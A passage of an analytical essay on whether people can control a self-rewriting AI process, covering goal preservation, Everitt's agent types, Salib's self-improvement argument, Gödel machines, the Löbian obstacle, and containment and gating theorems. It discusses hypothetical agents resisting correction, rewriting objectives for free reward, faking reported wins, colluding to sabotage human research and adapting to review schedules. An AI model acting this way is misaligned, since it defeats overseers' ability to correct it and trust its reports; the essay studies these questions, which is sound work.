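Wiener compared the machine's owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he can't sense where his limbs are. A person with a working off switch has much the same problem if he can't tell when to use it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner, who learns only from the heap of unsaleable bottles that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people can't intervene in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine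 is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel of IBM started work on the draughts program in the early 1950s, and it began beating him quite early on, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. In a passage abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

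Samuel and Wiener can both be right, because Samuel was writing about where a machine's purposes come from and Wiener about whether anyone can step in before it does damage. Wiener's bottle factory has only the purpose its owner gave it, and it still ruins him. Samuel's program supports Wiener's point better than Samuel's, since Samuel wrote the rule for adjusting the weights but did not choose the weights the program used to beat him. In a self-redesigning process, the rule itself can change. Each purpose would still derive from an earlier one, back to something a programmer wrote, but the derivation could be too long for anyone to follow.

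Samuel never came to share Wiener's later worries about automation. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on an earlier, more hopeful paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described those worries as "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and as largely unjustified. But he also pointed out that Wiener had felt safe in 1952 partly because he expected computers always to be severely limited, and that advances in electronics had since removed many of the limits. Samuel's own confidence was based on the computers of 1981, hardly any of which changed their own programs.

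Wiener's argument also has a gap, because people can control a fast process through a device that is just as fast. A fuse, for example, cuts off a current faster than any person could, though people have to decide beforehand what should trigger it. Wiener did not think the loss of control was inevitable. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

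### What a proof of impossibility must show

In a 2006 message to a mailing list, which Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky set out what a proof that an AI can't have stable goals would have to establish. It would have to show one of two things:

1. The AI can't modify itself, or copy itself onto new hardware, in such a way that its makers can know that whatever determines its aims will stay stable, with a low limit on the total chance of failure over many rounds of change.
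2. Its makers can't tie those aims, with the same assurance, to the results they intended, given that the AI's picture of the world keeps changing.

In both versions the chance of failure has to accumulate. Suppose each change has the same small chance *p* of destroying the goals, independently of the others. The chance that the goals survive *n* changes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, the goals have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a million changes, and in the long run they are almost certain to be destroyed.

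This arithmetic for impossibility assumes that *p* is constant and independent across changes. If the first change carries a risk of one in a thousand and each later change carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below two in a thousand however many changes follow. An impossibility proof would have to show that no design can make the risk fall fast enough to keep the total low.

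It would also have to deal with failures that are not independent. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 announcement of a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, explains that they were interested in mathematical proof to avoid adding a significant new, independent risk at every self-modification, not to guarantee absolute safety. If an AI proves each change safe from the same axioms, and those axioms are true, the millionth proof is as reliable as the first. Testing each change on sample problems lacks this property, so the announcement describes testing as unsuitable for changes that could damage the goals. It also says that proof will probably be useful only for certain kinds of change in the early stages, and that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work.

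Even a proof that met Yudkowsky's standard would leave open whether people could control the process from outside or harness it.

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who think control is possible. He argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before spending money on it, and that nobody has shown the control problem is solvable. The lack of a proof is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

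### Perfect control and reliable control

Control of a greenhouse is also imperfect, because a thermostat switches the heating on only after the temperature has drifted. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby observed that such a device can never be completely successful, because without errors it would have nothing to respond to. People still rely on thermostats because half a degree of drift does no harm.

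Control is reliable enough if the chance of an unacceptable failure, over the whole period that matters, is below a limit people accept, and if they have good grounds for believing that it is. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) accepts that some kinds of control may be possible in certain situations but thinks partial control is insufficient in most cases. He argues that AI can be made safer but never 100 percent safe, and that this is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. In the 2020 version, he denies that partial safety even exists when the stakes are that high, yet he ends by urging more safety research because people can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts". These two claims are hard to reconcile unless the degree of safety matters.

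*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast. In its reconstruction, Yampolskiy likens permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more. The paper compares him with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks gradual development and countermeasures can manage the risks. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

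If people can recover from a failure, they can correct errors after they appear, as a thermostat does. But if a single failure is final, the risk must be very low from the start. Keeping the chance of disaster over a century to one in a thousand would require an annual risk of about one in 100,000, and someone would have to be able to show that the risk was that low.

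## Whether a process that rewrites itself keeps the purpose it was given

According to premise 2, a design constrains a self-redesigning process only through features that survive rewriting. This is hard to deny, since a feature that has been removed can't constrain anything. The premise threatens human control only if the purpose is among the features removed, and a purpose is unusual because it may guide the choice of edits. A heating program can't protect its 19-degree target from an edit, but a process that chooses its own edits may judge them by its purpose and reject any that would replace it.

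Such a process could still lose its purpose, either because it doesn't tend to protect that purpose or because it protects it badly.

### Judging a change by present goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would be driven to preserve its goals (recounted in Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*). The system would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has, and those are more likely to be achieved if its future versions also work towards them.

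The philosopher Nick Bostrom included goal preservation in a list of instrumental goals, which are steps towards other goals. Reaching them helps "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (Bostrom, quoted in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026). The list in *Institutional AI* (2026) also includes self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

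*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that agents may have several final goals, and that what helps with one may not help with the whole set. The paper discusses self-preservation, but the objection also applies to goal preservation. Suppose a process has the goals of making steel and accepting its owner's edits. If the owner wants to delete the steel goal, resisting would serve the first goal but go against the second.

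In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's claim and finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires would have some bias towards choices that preserve those desires, though this is much weaker than a drive that every intelligent system must have.

### Three ways to score the future

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, an agent does two things at every step. It acts on the world, and it picks the objective it will have at the next step, which may be the one it has already. Each step earns a score between 0 and 1, and later scores count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total value is

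*s*₁ + γ*s*₂ + γ²*s*₃ + …

The agent makes whichever choice has the highest expected total. The three kinds differ in how they work out that total.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the objective it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present objective, but predicts that it will go on behaving as it does now, whatever it rewrites.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its present objective and predicts how its rewritten self will actually behave.

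In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its objective, by typing a certain command, with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three agents respond. Let γ be 0.9, so that a score of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per move by playing properly. After the rewrite, every move scores the same under its new objective, so it plays carelessly and earns only 0.1 per move in real reward. It can make a proper move and the rewrite in the same step.

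| Agent | Value of keeping the objective | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects the maximum score forever. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning at chess whichever option it chooses, so it sees no difference between them. The realistic agent gets 0.6 for the current move and 0.1 for each later move, and after discounting, the later moves add only 0.9 in total.

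Everitt and colleagues prove all three results in general form. A hedonistic agent does best by choosing an objective that is always fully satisfied, and may then act only to keep itself running. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original objective. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent changed itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem lets an agent break ties in any way, and its rewrites are still harmless.

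Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since they define performance by the original objective, which is what the realistic agent maximises. The theorem also rests on the strong assumptions that the agent never makes a mistake in maximising and that it knows which of its actions will rewrite it and what will follow. The theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened, because that leaves the objective unchanged.

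Still, the result shows that intelligence alone doesn't determine whether an agent keeps its purpose. A more intelligent hedonistic agent would abandon its purpose more efficiently. Everitt and colleagues associate hedonistic scoring with reinforcement learning, the reward-based method developers use to train many AI systems. Whoever builds a self-redesigning process would have to deliberately make it realistic.

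### The timing problem

Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about any rational agent, including agents quite unlike any that people have built. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They mean instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. An agent can be rational in this sense without having a good reason for its ends.

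In an example from Southan and colleagues, as simplified by a critic in a LessWrong discussion of their paper, a woman called Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. The question is whether she acted irrationally on either day. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never failed to take the means to a goal she had, because she worked towards the goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

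The critic replies that Marian went wrong on the first day, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall then, and she needed to keep that goal to get one.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection and call it the delay objection. They accept that an agent normally acts irrationally if it deprives itself now of a means it will need later. But they make an exception when that means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when the failure comes. The critic replies that the irrationality lies in neglecting the means, whether or not the agent still has the goal later.

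The critic's argument seems stronger. If Marian had sold her brushes on the first day, everyone would agree that she made her mistake then, before the lack of brushes had stopped her from painting anything. Making an exception for goals needs a separate justification, and the fact that she won't mind later doesn't seem to provide one.

Several people in the discussion suspected that the paper had merely described a short-sighted agent, or Everitt's hedonistic one. Southan rejected both readings. A hedonistic agent gains something by changing its goal, whereas he claims only that an agent that abandons a goal has broken no rule. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. He also finds it plausible that people will build AIs whose preferences happen to protect themselves, but points out that this is a prediction about particular machines, while the original thesis was supposed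 to cover all machines.

Premise 2 depends more on how an agent will behave than on how it should behave. If engineers manage to build a realistic agent, it will protect its objective whether or not philosophers think it has to. The timing problem weakens the inference from "this process is highly rational" to "this process will keep its goals", but the example of the hedonistic agent had already weakened it.

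### Salib's case against self-improvement

If a process does judge changes by its present goals, it has a reason to be wary of improving itself. Salib develops this point at length in a text that was posted in 2026 but is older than that. He circulated a working paper in May 2023, and Lawfare published his article a year later.

Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and is considering whether to build a more capable AI. If it gives the new AI a different goal, such as collecting steel, the new AI may take the first one apart for its metal. Copying the goal may not help either, because a goal that rewards each AI for the clips it makes itself would make the two AIs rivals. The first AI could instead give both systems a single shared objective, or retrain itself rather than build a second system.

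Even then, the goal could change during training, because systems often learn to pursue something that accompanied the reward instead of the reward itself. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn rewards. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Similarly, the paper-clip AI might have learned to value bending metal while its successor learned to value casting it, and the successor would then be a failure by the standards of the AI that built it.

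The maker also couldn't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because the goal would be spread across billions of parameters that neither humans nor the AI can interpret. Salib notes in a shorter version that a successor whose goals had drifted would resist being changed back, since it would protect its new goals as its maker had protected the old ones.

Whether an AI holds back from self-improvement depends on which of three abilities it acquires first: improving itself, recognising the danger, or making a successor share its goals. Salib goes through all six possible orders. He expects AIs to recognise the danger first and learn to pass on their goals last, because most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the intended goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level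 off when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't favour that prediction. Language models could already explain the danger when Salib wrote, including the danger that one AI poses to another. Yet by METR's estimate, progress at Anthropic has sped up, largely with the models' help. Salib could fairly reply that people are directing this work and that the models may not have goals stable enough to protect. He explicitly excludes tool-like systems from his argument. But if AI research can keep accelerating with such systems, his argument is less reassuring than its title suggests.

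The reasoning also leaves out the gain from self-improvement, which has to be weighed against the risk of losing one's goals. Suppose that, by its current standards, an AI would achieve 10 by staying as it is, 100 through a successor that shared its goals, and nothing through one that didn't. Self-improvement would be worthwhile if the chance of keeping its goals was above 10 percent. The threshold falls further if people are about to replace the AI anyway, which Salib thinks they probably would once they had a better model. He suggests that AIs might respond by cooperating to sabotage human research, and that they could cooperate more easily than humans because there might be few of them and they could show one another their code. That is possible, but gambling on self-improvement looks simpler.

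Salib mentions a safer option, in which an AI leaves its program alone and improves its hardware so that the same mind runs faster. But the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and Salib suspects that even a change of speed could alter the AI's goals.

### The Gödel machine

A cautious process could require proof before rewriting itself, as the Gödel machine does. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an initial program with two parts. One deals with the outside world, and may do so quite poorly, while the other searches for proofs.

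The proof searcher works from axioms, statements assumed to be true without proof. They describe how the hardware changes state, what is known about the environment, the machine's initial program, and its purpose, written as a utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total goes up by 3 whenever a certain pair of input bits is 11.

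The searcher tests candidate rewrites, each paired with a possible proof that making the rewrite now will yield more utility than leaving the program as it is. When the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

The machine compares each rewrite with leaving the program as it is. An unchanged machine would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the value of waiting includes the value of any later discoveries. A rewrite that passes must therefore be better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that, given its axioms and resources, the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

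*Model-based Utility Functions* reports, citing a later paper by Schmidhuber, that the machine could rewrite its utility function only after proving that the change was useful according to the current one. Its purpose is therefore as safe as that of Everitt's realistic agent, and for the same reason.

The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that every consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also runs out of time and memory. Schmidhuber dismisses this limit because, if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers adopt unproved improvements all the time after testing them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

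The guarantee also holds only as long as the axioms are true. Schmidhuber's machine always runs on the same hardware, which the axioms describe exactly. If a process also designed its own chips, it would need true axioms about chips that didn't exist yet.

### Why a reasoner has trouble trusting its successor

When a rewrite replaces the proof searcher, a further difficulty is whether the machine can trust proofs it hasn't seen. To show that the rewrite is good, the machine has to show that the new searcher will make good decisions, and those decisions will depend on such proofs.

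Suppose that an agent reasons in a proof system *T* and wants to build a successor that will also act only on proofs in *T*. If the successor is cleverer, the agent can't list its future actions and check each one, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is good.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be good.

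The agent can use step 2 only if *T* proves it. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that *T* can't prove it unless *T* is inconsistent. According to Löb's theorem, whenever *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ" for any statement φ, *T* also proves φ. If *T* proved this conditional for every φ, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "if *T* proves *L*, then φ", and assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". The following argument can be carried out inside *T*. Suppose that *T* proves *L*. Then *T* also proves that *T* proves *L*, because proofs in *T* can be checked in *T*. From these two facts, *T* proves φ, so φ is true by the assumption. Therefore, if *T* proves *L*, then φ. This statement is *L*, and we derived it inside *T*, so *T* proves *L*. It follows that *T* proves φ.

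Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. A tiling agent approves successors much like itself, goals included, so the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. An agent blocked by the obstacle could still approve a successor by proving that each of the successor's actions was good, but then the successor could do only what the agent had already worked out.

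The simplest way around the obstacle is to have the agent reason in a stronger system than its successor. If *T*₁ is *T* plus the axiom that whatever *T* proves is true, an agent that reasons in *T*₁ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*. Adding another level, *T*₂, allows two generations of successors, and a hundred levels allow a hundred. But each successor reasons in a weaker system than its parent, even though the redesign is meant to improve the agent, and the last one cannot approve any successor.

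A subtler method leaves the number of remaining levels as an unspecified symbol, so that parent and successor can use the same system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded such methods as only a partial answer. They had only a crude way to extend them to agents that reason with probabilities, as any real-world agent must.

If an agent required proof that a successor was good enough and couldn't find it, the agent would leave itself unchanged and keep its purpose. So the obstacle doesn't show that self-redesign destroys a purpose. The purpose is at risk when the agent relaxes its standard and accepts a successor that is very probably good enough.

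### Small errors over many rewrites

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies what happens when an agent in Everitt's model is almost perfect but has one of four flaws. The agent may make slightly suboptimal choices, have a slightly wrong picture of what humans value, have a slightly wrong picture of its environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate.

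With the last three flaws, the ability to self-modify does no extra harm in the worst case. An agent with slightly wrong values pursues them faithfully, and so do its successors. The first flaw behaves differently. If an agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, the loss by step *t* can be as large as

ε/γ^(*t* − 1),

up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything there is to lose. This grows exponentially with time.

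With γ = 0.9, as in the chess example, an agent can lose at most 10. Let ε be 0.01, a thousandth of that.

| Step | Largest possible loss from slightly suboptimal choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

By comparison, an error of 0.01 in the agent's values costs at most 0.2, however long the agent runs.

This happens because the agent discounts the future. At step 1, a rewrite that will ruin everything from step 67 onwards lowers the discounted value by only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01, so an agent that overlooks differences of 0.01 may accept it. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, would take over 900 steps to reach total loss, but would still reach it eventually.

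These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues point out that a real agent need not do so badly. In their model, the agent can make any change to itself at any time, and no human corrects it. They also treat ε as a fixed limit, whereas in reality large errors might be rarer than small ones, and an agent might become more careful as it improved. But the result does show that Everitt's theorem is fragile, because in this model even a nearly perfect agent is not guaranteed to stay close to its original purpose.

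### Scoring better and learning less

So far this section has covered objectives written down in advance. Developers more often try to convey what they want through examples and feedback, and a process that learns its purpose this way has to remain able to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows how self-improvement can undermine that ability.

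In their example, a learner sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial at each number. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, so it can separate the classes at only one point. A polynomial of degree 19 can change sign 19 times, which is enough to fit 20 labelled examples perfectly even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. In that case, the perfect fit does not help the learner classify the next number.

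Suppose the learner may raise the degree of the polynomial it fits whenever doing so improves its score on the evidence it has. Each change looks like an improvement, but after enough of them the learner can fit any data, and its fit no longer helps it predict new cases. Wang and colleagues call this the utility–learning tension, because the changes that score best now can destroy the conditions for learning later.

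They measure a learner's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree *d* this is *d* + 1. They prove that a process remains guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever their source, if and only if there is a fixed upper limit on the VC dimension of the whole collection of models it could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. They propose a gate that accepts a change only if it improves the score on fresh data and keeps the VC dimension under a cap, which can rise as the amount of data grows.

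A process can lose the guarantee and still have the ability. Large neural networks, for example, can memorise their training data and often still do well on new cases. The theorem also assumes that all the examples come from one unchanging source. But it does show that an intact objective isn't enough. A process could still aim to do what people approve of but, after many apparent improvements, be worse at working out what that is.

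### When the purpose was wrong to begin with

A realistic agent protects whatever objective it starts with, so it will resist if its designers try to correct a mistake in that objective, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the owner of the chess agent decides that it should sometimes let beginners win. This would reduce the value under its present objective from 6 to perhaps 4, so the agent has the same reason to refuse the correction as to refuse the rewrite that gives full marks for nothing.

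Designers who are unsure what to aim for might build an agent whose objective changes as it learns more about what people want. According to Everitt and colleagues, a realistic agent of this kind would have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because it would evaluate every later refinement by its first, rough objective and count it as a loss. They raise a similar worry about exploration, in which an agent tries actions to find out what happens. Since these actions usually lower the expected score, the agent may remove its own tendency to explore.

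An agent can also become hard to correct without resisting anybody. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a learner that responds both to rewards for its tasks and to corrections from people. If it keeps editing its own learning rule to score better on the tasks, the weight it gives to corrections may shrink towards zero, so that they have less and less effect even while it does its tasks well. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, supported by a small artificial experiment, and do not claim to have seen it in any deployed system. Ordinary tests of behaviour would probably miss the change, since they measure how well the system performs today.

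An agent that fails to preserve its purpose doesn't solve this problem. A hedonistic agent would abandon a bad objective as readily as a good one, but it would replace it with one that is trivially easy to satisfy, and it would do the same with any corrected objective the designers gave it. The designers need an agent that keeps its purpose when it rewrites itself but gives it up when they ask, a property known as corrigibility.

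## Whether each change can be checked before it is accepted

Designers who want a process to stay corrigible, or to keep any other feature, could check each change before accepting it and reject any that would remove the feature. According to premise 3, no such check can guarantee that the feature survives. Theorems about computer programs support this premise, and most of them are old and well established.

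### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts from 1 to 100, and others run forever, such as one that counts up until it runs out of numbers. For most programs it is less obvious whether they will stop, and running the program doesn't settle it, because a program that is still running may stop later. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine with only five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, so anyone who gave up after 47 million steps and concluded that it runs forever would have been wrong.

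The halting problem is to find one method that can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method:

1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Use H to write another program, D. D takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite. It runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and it stops if H's answer is "runs forever".
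3. Give D its own text. If H's answer is that D stops, D runs forever. If H's answer is that D runs forever, D stops.
4. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to almost everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

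For example, suppose we want to know whether a program answers 4 to "2 + 2". For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then answers 4. The new program answers 4 only if M stops, so a method that could always check whether a program answers 4 would also solve the halting problem.

Both theorems rule out any method that gives the right answer for all programs. A method can still give the right answer for many programs and return "don't know" for the rest. The theorems also don't apply to properties of a program's text, so it is easy to check whether a program is shorter than 1,000 lines or contains a command for deleting files.

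### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same trick to harm. They had posted the argument in a 2016 preprint. It runs as follows:

1. To contain a superintelligent program R, a controller must let R run on an input D if and only if the run will not harm humans. D may be as complicated as the state of the world.
2. The controller therefore needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always gives the right answer.
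3. Consider a program called HaltHarm. It runs any program T on any input I, and then does something harmful. Running T is harmless in itself, because T has no connection to the outside world.
4. HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T stops on I.
5. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.
6. A superintelligence could run any program on any input, so no controller can contain it.

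The Max Planck Society presented this research to the public in *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, explains there that people would not know whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped in order to contain the AI.

A time limit would solve Rahwan's problem. The controller could block any action that it had not shown to be harmless within an hour. It would also block some harmless actions, and step 1 excludes such a controller because "if and only if" requires it to allow every harmless run. But most people would call an AI contained if it never harmed anyone, even if the controller occasionally blocked a harmless action.

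In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge objected that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. The response also mentions an operating system that engineers have proved to be correctly implemented.

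This reply isn't quite enough, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program. It runs whatever program it receives and does something harmful if that program finishes, so no method can tell, for every input, whether HaltHarm will do harm. CSER's better answer is that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. An AI could also run arbitrary programs safely if it ran them on a computer with no connection to anything it could damage.

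Fox (2024), a physicist, disputes the use of Rice's theorem, arguing that it cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait. The theorem is about what programs compute, but whether a machine harms anyone also depends on what the machine is connected to.

Alfonseca and colleagues qualify the claim in their title. The 2021 version adds that approximate methods could at best leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They point out that people use phones even though nobody has proved that opening an app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it does not follow from the theorem.

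In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses the argument and four others against "complete control", meaning the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. The paper recommends putting resources into managing the risks instead. Few engineers have complete control over anything in this sense, so we can infer little from its absence about whether people could control a self-redesigning process well enough.

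### A change that is good only if the gate rejects it

The containment argument is about what a program will do, whereas premise 3 is about changes to a program. Moser and colleagues model these directly. Every program has a true score, which may be impossible to compute. A gate examines the current program *p* and a proposed replacement *q*, and always decides either to accept or to reject. The gate is

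- sound if every change it accepts raises the true score, and
- complete if it accepts every change that raises the true score.

The theorem is that no gate can be both sound and complete. Either property alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that rejects every change is sound and one that accepts every change is complete.

For the proof, let a program score 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and let it score 0 otherwise. The current program *p* outputs 0, so it scores 0. The proposed program *q* contains a copy of the gate. It runs the gate on *p* and *q* to find out whether the gate will accept *q*, and then does the following:

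| Gate's decision | Output of *q* | Score of *q* | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted a change that is no improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected an improvement |

To do this, *q* needs access to its own text, and Stephen Kleene proved that such programs exist. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another.

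Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem, but their proof adds an explicit example of a change that defeats the gate. The example is an extreme case of a familiar problem, in which an AI learns what its reviewer rewards and produces that instead of good work.

The theorem is less worrying for someone who cares mainly about safety, because if the gate rejects *q*, the process misses an improvement but nothing bad happens. A sound gate can exist, and soundness is what prevents disasters.

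Could a cleverer kind of gate avoid the theorem? Moser and colleagues consider several.

A gate might only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals, rather than judge them all. A list can be constructed that defeats this gate, even if the gate can read the code that generates the proposals. The first proposal is an improvement unless the gate chooses it, and all the others are copies of the current program. The gate therefore either chooses a bad proposal or misses the only improvement.

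A gate could toss coins so that a proposal can't compute its decision in advance, but no such gate can always finish and be wrong at most a third of the time on every proposal. If one could, another program could try every possible sequence of tosses and take the more common answer. That program would be a sound and complete gate that uses no coins, which can't exist.

Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to find the proposal that defeats the gate, but that proposal still exists, and an AI could learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. Giving the gate a memory doesn't help, because for every state the gate can be in, some proposal defeats it.

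The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that relies on human judgment, because such a gate is not a computable procedure in the required sense. This doesn't show that human reviewers are any good at spotting bad changes.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to a different check, whether a system has general intelligence. No computable procedure, including one that an AI runs on itself, can certify this both soundly and completely. Majumdar concludes that self-improvement schemes are ill-posed if they depend on an AI certifying its own generality. But a process can improve itself without such a certificate. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, only had to test whether its successors could run, edit code and solve coding tasks.

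### Time limits and slow answers

The proof about *q* works only if programs have no time limit. If a program must instead answer within a fixed number of steps, *T*, and the gate checks a fixed number of proposals, the gate can run every proposal for *T* steps and choose one that scores higher than the current program. Moser and colleagues prove that this gate chooses only proposals that raise the timed score, and that it always finds one if the list contains any.

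The trick that defeated the other gates no longer works. To use it, a proposal would have to run the whole gate inside itself, but the gate takes more than *T* steps because it has to run proposals for *T* steps. The proposal would run out of time and score 0.

Real systems already work like this, since they use time limits and consider a finite number of proposals. However, the guarantee applies to the score computed within the time limit, not to the true score.

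Moser and colleagues show how far a program's measured score can diverge from its true score. Suppose a program has six tasks. Its true score is the number of tasks it eventually gets right, and its measured score is the number it gets right before the time limit. The first version gets everything right but always answers too late. Each change makes one slow answer fast and another wrong.

| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
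|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three changes, which is correct by its own standard. None of the programs tries to predict or deceive the gate. The loss is in answers that arrive after its check ends.

A longer test would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a higher limit. A process that can learn when the longer tests take place may adapt to the schedule, and the researchers do not settle how fast the true score could then fall.

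### Whether certified safety can last

A system's score may go up while a safety feature disappears, so a theorem about improvement doesn't directly settle whether safety can last. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that a system can't have both certifiable safety and unrestricted self-modification. According to the paper, no algorithm can tell from a system's present safety whether its next version will be safe. It also argues that lasting safety could be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system would no longer be general.

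The paper represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. The theorem makes three main assumptions about the rule:

- How the next version behaves depends only on how the current version behaves, and not on how its code is written.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and the rule turns it into another unsafe program.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

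The assumption about behaviour is unrealistic, because a real process edits code, and it might edit two programs differently even if they behave the same way. But the assumption that the rule makes some safe program unsafe matters more, because it excludes every rule that always preserves safety.

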